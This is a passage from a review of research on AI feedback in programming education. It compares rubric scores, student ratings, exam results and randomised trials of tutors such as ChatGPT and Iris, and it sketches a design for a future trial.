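The researchers also tested which rubric scores were associated with students' opinions of the feedback. Students had rated 3,869 messages, about 38% of the sample, on a scale from "misleading or wrong" to "helpful, all fixed". The researchers counted the top two levels as helpful and fitted three logistic regressions, one with the rubric scores, one with use and success, and one with all of these. All three controlled for semester.

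In the combined model, the coefficient for use is 0.434. If a message with none of its sentences used had a 50% chance of a helpful rating, a message with all of them used would have a 61% chance. Giving guidance has a coefficient of 0.349, which would raise a 50% chance to 59%. Identifying the mistake has a coefficient of −0.524, which would lower a 50% chance to 37%. The researchers suggest that students don't like to hear what is wrong without hearing what to do next. But that coefficient is imprecise because only a few messages failed to identify a mistake.

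Niousha and colleagues conclude that use and success are more strongly associated with perceived helpfulness than the rubric scores are, though the models' overall fit differs little. Pseudo-R², a rough counterpart of explained variance, is 0.0048 for the rubric model, 0.0047 for the model with use and success, and 0.0064 for the two combined. The use-and-success model fits about as well with two predictors as the rubric model does with seven, but all three models leave nearly all the variation in students' ratings unexplained.

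Some of the significance levels also need checking. The reported standard error for the semester is about 0.05, but with 3,869 ratings it can't be below about 0.075. The standard error for success is also too small for that many ratings.

A student who has just had a program fixed will naturally call the feedback helpful, especially on a scale whose top level is "all fixed". The researchers didn't measure learning and don't claim that perceived helpfulness reflects it.

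### The level of help and exam scores

Lee and colleagues did have exam results, for 181 of the students in the AI course at Massachusetts. Students could use the model for their assignments but sat three exams without it. For each exam, the researchers first predicted scores from students' earlier marks and how often students had sent each kind of message, such as a conceptual question or a request for code. They then added to the prediction the average level of help each student had received so far, on the scale from 0 (minimal) to 4 (solving).

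| Exam | Students | Variance explained without the level of help | With it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 147 | 12.3% | 14.3% | 0.07 |
| Second | 173 | 30.3% | 31.4% | 0.10 |
| Third | 173 | 24.0% | 25.0% | 0.15 |

More help was associated with slightly higher scores on the first two exams and slightly lower scores on the third. None of the increases was statistically significant. The pattern was the same when the researchers replaced the average with how often students received full solutions or low levels of help.

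This is weak evidence that it doesn't matter how much an assistant gives away. Over 95% of the answers were explanations or solutions, so hardly any student can have received mostly hints, and the comparison reveals little about how that would affect students. Nearly all the remaining variation was between explaining and solving. The automatic classifier most often confused these two, and errors of that kind tend to hide a real relationship.

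The first step of the analysis removes more of the variation, because students who ask for code usually get it. Once the model accounts for how often students asked, the level of help has little left to explain. The sample is also small. If the level of help did explain one more percentage point of the variance, a study with 173 students would detect it only about a third of the time.

Lee and colleagues say the result doesn't imply that the level of help has no effect. The levels also weren't assigned at random.

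### With the assistant and without it

Randomised trials deal with that last problem. Maciej Pankiewicz and Ryan Baker worked on two that tested explanations of compiler errors, the messages a programmer gets when the computer can't translate a program.

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* summarises an experiment that Pankiewicz and Baker published in 2025, with 248 students in an introductory course at a European university. All the students received the standard messages, and half also received explanations from GPT-4o. Of the students who got explanations, 81% rated them very or extremely useful. Two months after a pre-test, everyone took a post-test without the explanations. The students who had previously received them finished in 27 minutes, compared with 33 for the others, but the two groups' scores didn't differ significantly. Finishing sooner without help is a gain, though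 a smaller one than a teacher might expect from the students' ratings.

Zhou, Pankiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of LLM Feedback on Learner Persistence in Programming*, randomly divided 257 beginners in a programming course into two groups and gave both 141 optional C# tasks across 14 modules. In the first half of each module, one group received GPT-4's explanations of compiler errors, which described the error and a way to fix it but didn't include corrected code. In the second half, both groups received only the standard compiler messages.

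With the explanations on, students' final scores were about three percentage points higher. They were less likely to take unusually long over a task, and less likely to submit seven or more times without solving it, which researchers call wheel spinning. With the explanations off, the only advantage that remained was that students were less likely to take unusually long over challenging tasks.

"Disappeared" is a fair description for only some of these measures. The advantage in final scores fell from 2.9 points to 1.6, and although only one of these estimates was significant, both are so imprecise that they could easily reflect the same true effect. The evidence of a change is better for time and wheel spinning, where the estimates moved from a clear advantage to a slight disadvantage. Zhou and colleagues add that compiler errors probably affected fewer than 10% of submissions, so students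 may have seen too few explanations to learn much from them.

A trial at the Technical University of Munich compared a tutor that withholds solutions with a chatbot that doesn't. Students had 90 minutes for an exercise in which several parts of a program run at once. Some had Iris, the university's own tutor, which gives hints without full solutions. Others had ChatGPT, and the rest had only ordinary web resources. Iris' *Study Results*, published by the tutor's developers, gives these figures for the 275 students in the analysis:

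| | ChatGPT | Iris | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average exercise score | 71.8% | 57.5% | 29.9% |
| Rating for "feedback helpful" | 3.98 | 3.54 | – |
| Rating for "helped resolve exercise issues" | 4.08 | 3.49 | – |
| Average frustration (lower is better) | 3.13 | 3.21 | 4.09 |

Exercise scores were a poor measure of learning. The ChatGPT group scored far higher on the exercise than the other two groups, but all three improved from the knowledge test before the exercise to the one after it, with no significant difference between them. They didn't differ significantly in understanding code either.

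*The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026), the university's summary of the trial, says that unrestricted AI creates a "comfort trap" that hides "less learning". The trial doesn't support the claim of "less learning", since ChatGPT users learned about as much as everyone else. It also doesn't prove that the tutors are equally good. With about 90 students per group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and 177 of the original 452 participants were missing from the analysis. No one tested the students again weeks later.

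Help can also raise students' performance while reducing how much they remember. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, had students write three short programs in C with either ChatGPT or a web search. Among the 55 students they analysed, those with ChatGPT scored 89% for their programs and the others 69%, but the ChatGPT group did worse on a recall test.

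The average effect of generative AI on learning is uncertain for programming as a whole. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies with 1,069 participants and found an average gain in exam performance of 0.14 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.47, so the true average could be a modest loss or a fairly large gain. Only four of the ten studies were experiments. In three, students with AI could still use it in the exam, so their scores reflect both what they had learned and what the assistant could do for them. Results differed significantly depending on whether the exam allowed AI.

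What students ask for also seems to affect how much they learn. *Training to Code with Generative AI* (2024) combines field data with two preregistered laboratory experiments. Students learned more when they asked a model for explanations and less when they asked it to solve practice exercises. Being able to copy and paste encouraged them to ask for solutions. A rater who reads only the model's answers can't tell whether students were able to copy and paste.

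Most of these trials compare AI help with no AI help. They show that students' performance with an assistant is a poor predictor of their performance without one, but they can't show whether students learn more from answers with higher rubric scores.

### When experts and students disagree

*Feasibility Study of Augmenting Teaching Assistants with AI for CS1 Programming Feedback* (Ahmed, Sahai and colleagues, 2025) compared expert ratings with students' opinions and results in a graded lab at IIT Kanpur in India. The 185 students had three hours to solve two problems in C. On the easier problem, students who asked for help received hints from GPT-4 Turbo in either its default style or a Socratic style. For example, one student got a default hint to loop through an array and print each position, while another got a Socratic hint asking what data type could keep track of a traveller's position.

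The experts rated the Socratic hints as more accurate and more helpful, but students slightly preferred the default hints on both counts. Students solved the problem at similar rates with either kind, 19 of 23 with default hints and 18 of 23 with Socratic hints. With such small groups, the trial could have missed a large difference.

The disagreement over accuracy is more worrying than the one over helpfulness, because people can reasonably differ on whether a question helps, but students are poorly placed to notice a false hint. About 9% of the AI's feedback contained invented problems or other false statements. Experts marked such feedback down, while students were often satisfied with it. Similarly, most students in Bo and colleagues' study couldn't tell the agreeable chatbot from the corrective one. Student ratings are therefore a weak check on accuracy, though better evidence of whether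 an answer was pleasant to use.

On the harder problem, human teaching assistants answered the requests, and some wrote their own replies while others started from an AI draft. The experts preferred replies that began as default-style drafts to replies the assistants wrote alone, and students rated them as more accurate. Yet students whose assistants wrote alone needed significantly fewer attempts than those whose assistants had default-style drafts.

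Ahmed and colleagues' explanation is that the purely human replies dealt with the next step, while the AI's feedback tended to list every mistake at once. The human replies averaged 13 words and sometimes gave away the answer. The AI's feedback averaged 129 words per program. A rubric that rewards completeness would favour the AI's feedback, although a student can act on only one thing at a time. But the group with default-style drafts had only five students, and the share who solved the problem was about the same in all three groups (36% to 40%). Students may also have made fewer attempts only because someone gave them the answer.

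The human assistants didn't fix the bad drafts. They often added comments, but only one edited the AI's text and none deleted any of it. Human review therefore won't necessarily protect students from errors they can't spot themselves.

Even within one study, different measures of what students do can support different conclusions. Heickal and Lan randomly assigned 215 Python students to receive hints in ordinary language, failing test cases, or no AI feedback after incorrect submissions. Students who received the hints were more likely to finish and finished faster, but the change in pass rate from one submission to the next stayed near zero in every group. An evaluator who judged each hint by the next submission could easily have concluded that the hints had no effect.

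### The missing trial

A researcher could test whether a criterion belongs in a rubric by varying only that quality of the answers and measuring what students can later do on their own. For withholding solutions, the two-semester trial of Socratic hints by Liding and colleagues came closest to such a test. Eastwood and colleagues tested students immediately afterwards rather than later, and Tran and colleagues' slow assistant differed in pace as well as in what it withheld.

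There is more evidence outside programming. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, identified six experiments that steered randomly chosen groups of learners towards different ways of using the same AI tool. In four of them, learners steered towards working with the AI, instead of letting it do the task, scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. The Iris trial is one of the two exceptions. In the other, learners given written guidance pasted questions into the chatbot less often but didn't score higher on exams.

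These experiments suggest that how students get help can affect what they learn, but they don't isolate the effect of any single rubric criterion. In one of the four, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, school students in Turkey used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of solutions. Teachers had designed the hints, so the answers may have become more accurate as well as less revealing. The other three used written guidance, a fixed sequence of prompts or a requirement to take notes. These change what the student does more than what the assistant writes.

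In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors built many different tools, including syllabus guides, Socratic coaches and practice exams, so nobody can trace the learning gain to a single quality. *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026) tests a narrower change, the amount of guidance in three types of feedback. Students solved exercises faster with AI feedback than with compiler messages alone, and slightly faster still when the feedback was less guided. But the study measured performance only while students had the feedback, and it leaves longer-term learning to later research.

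No trial of this kind seems to exist in programming education for accuracy, relevance or plain language. One for plain language wouldn't be hard to design. When students asked about a bug like the one in has_repeats, half would get the version full of "reflexive cases" and "equality predicates", and half would get the plain one. Raters would score a sample of both to check that only the clarity differed. A few weeks later, all the students would repair a new program without an assistant.

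Accuracy is harder to test, since no teacher should give students false answers on purpose. An expert could instead correct the mistakes in half of the replies before they went out. The other half would need the same delay, so that the two halves didn't also differ in speed. Ahmed and colleagues similarly delayed the AI's hints to match the pace of human assistants.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that such a design can work over several months. Students in a high school Python programme in Taipei were randomly split into two groups, which had the same lessons and chatbot but got practice problems in a different order. After about five months, they sat an exam at school without digital devices. The same design could test a rubric criterion by varying the wording of the chatbot's answers instead of the order of the problems.

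The main obstacle is the number of students a trial needs. If clearer answers raised later scores by 0.15 standard deviations, a trial would need about 700 students per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Adjusting for an earlier test that predicted half of the variation in later scores would cut that to about 350 per group. The Berkeley course enrols more than enough students for this in a single semester.
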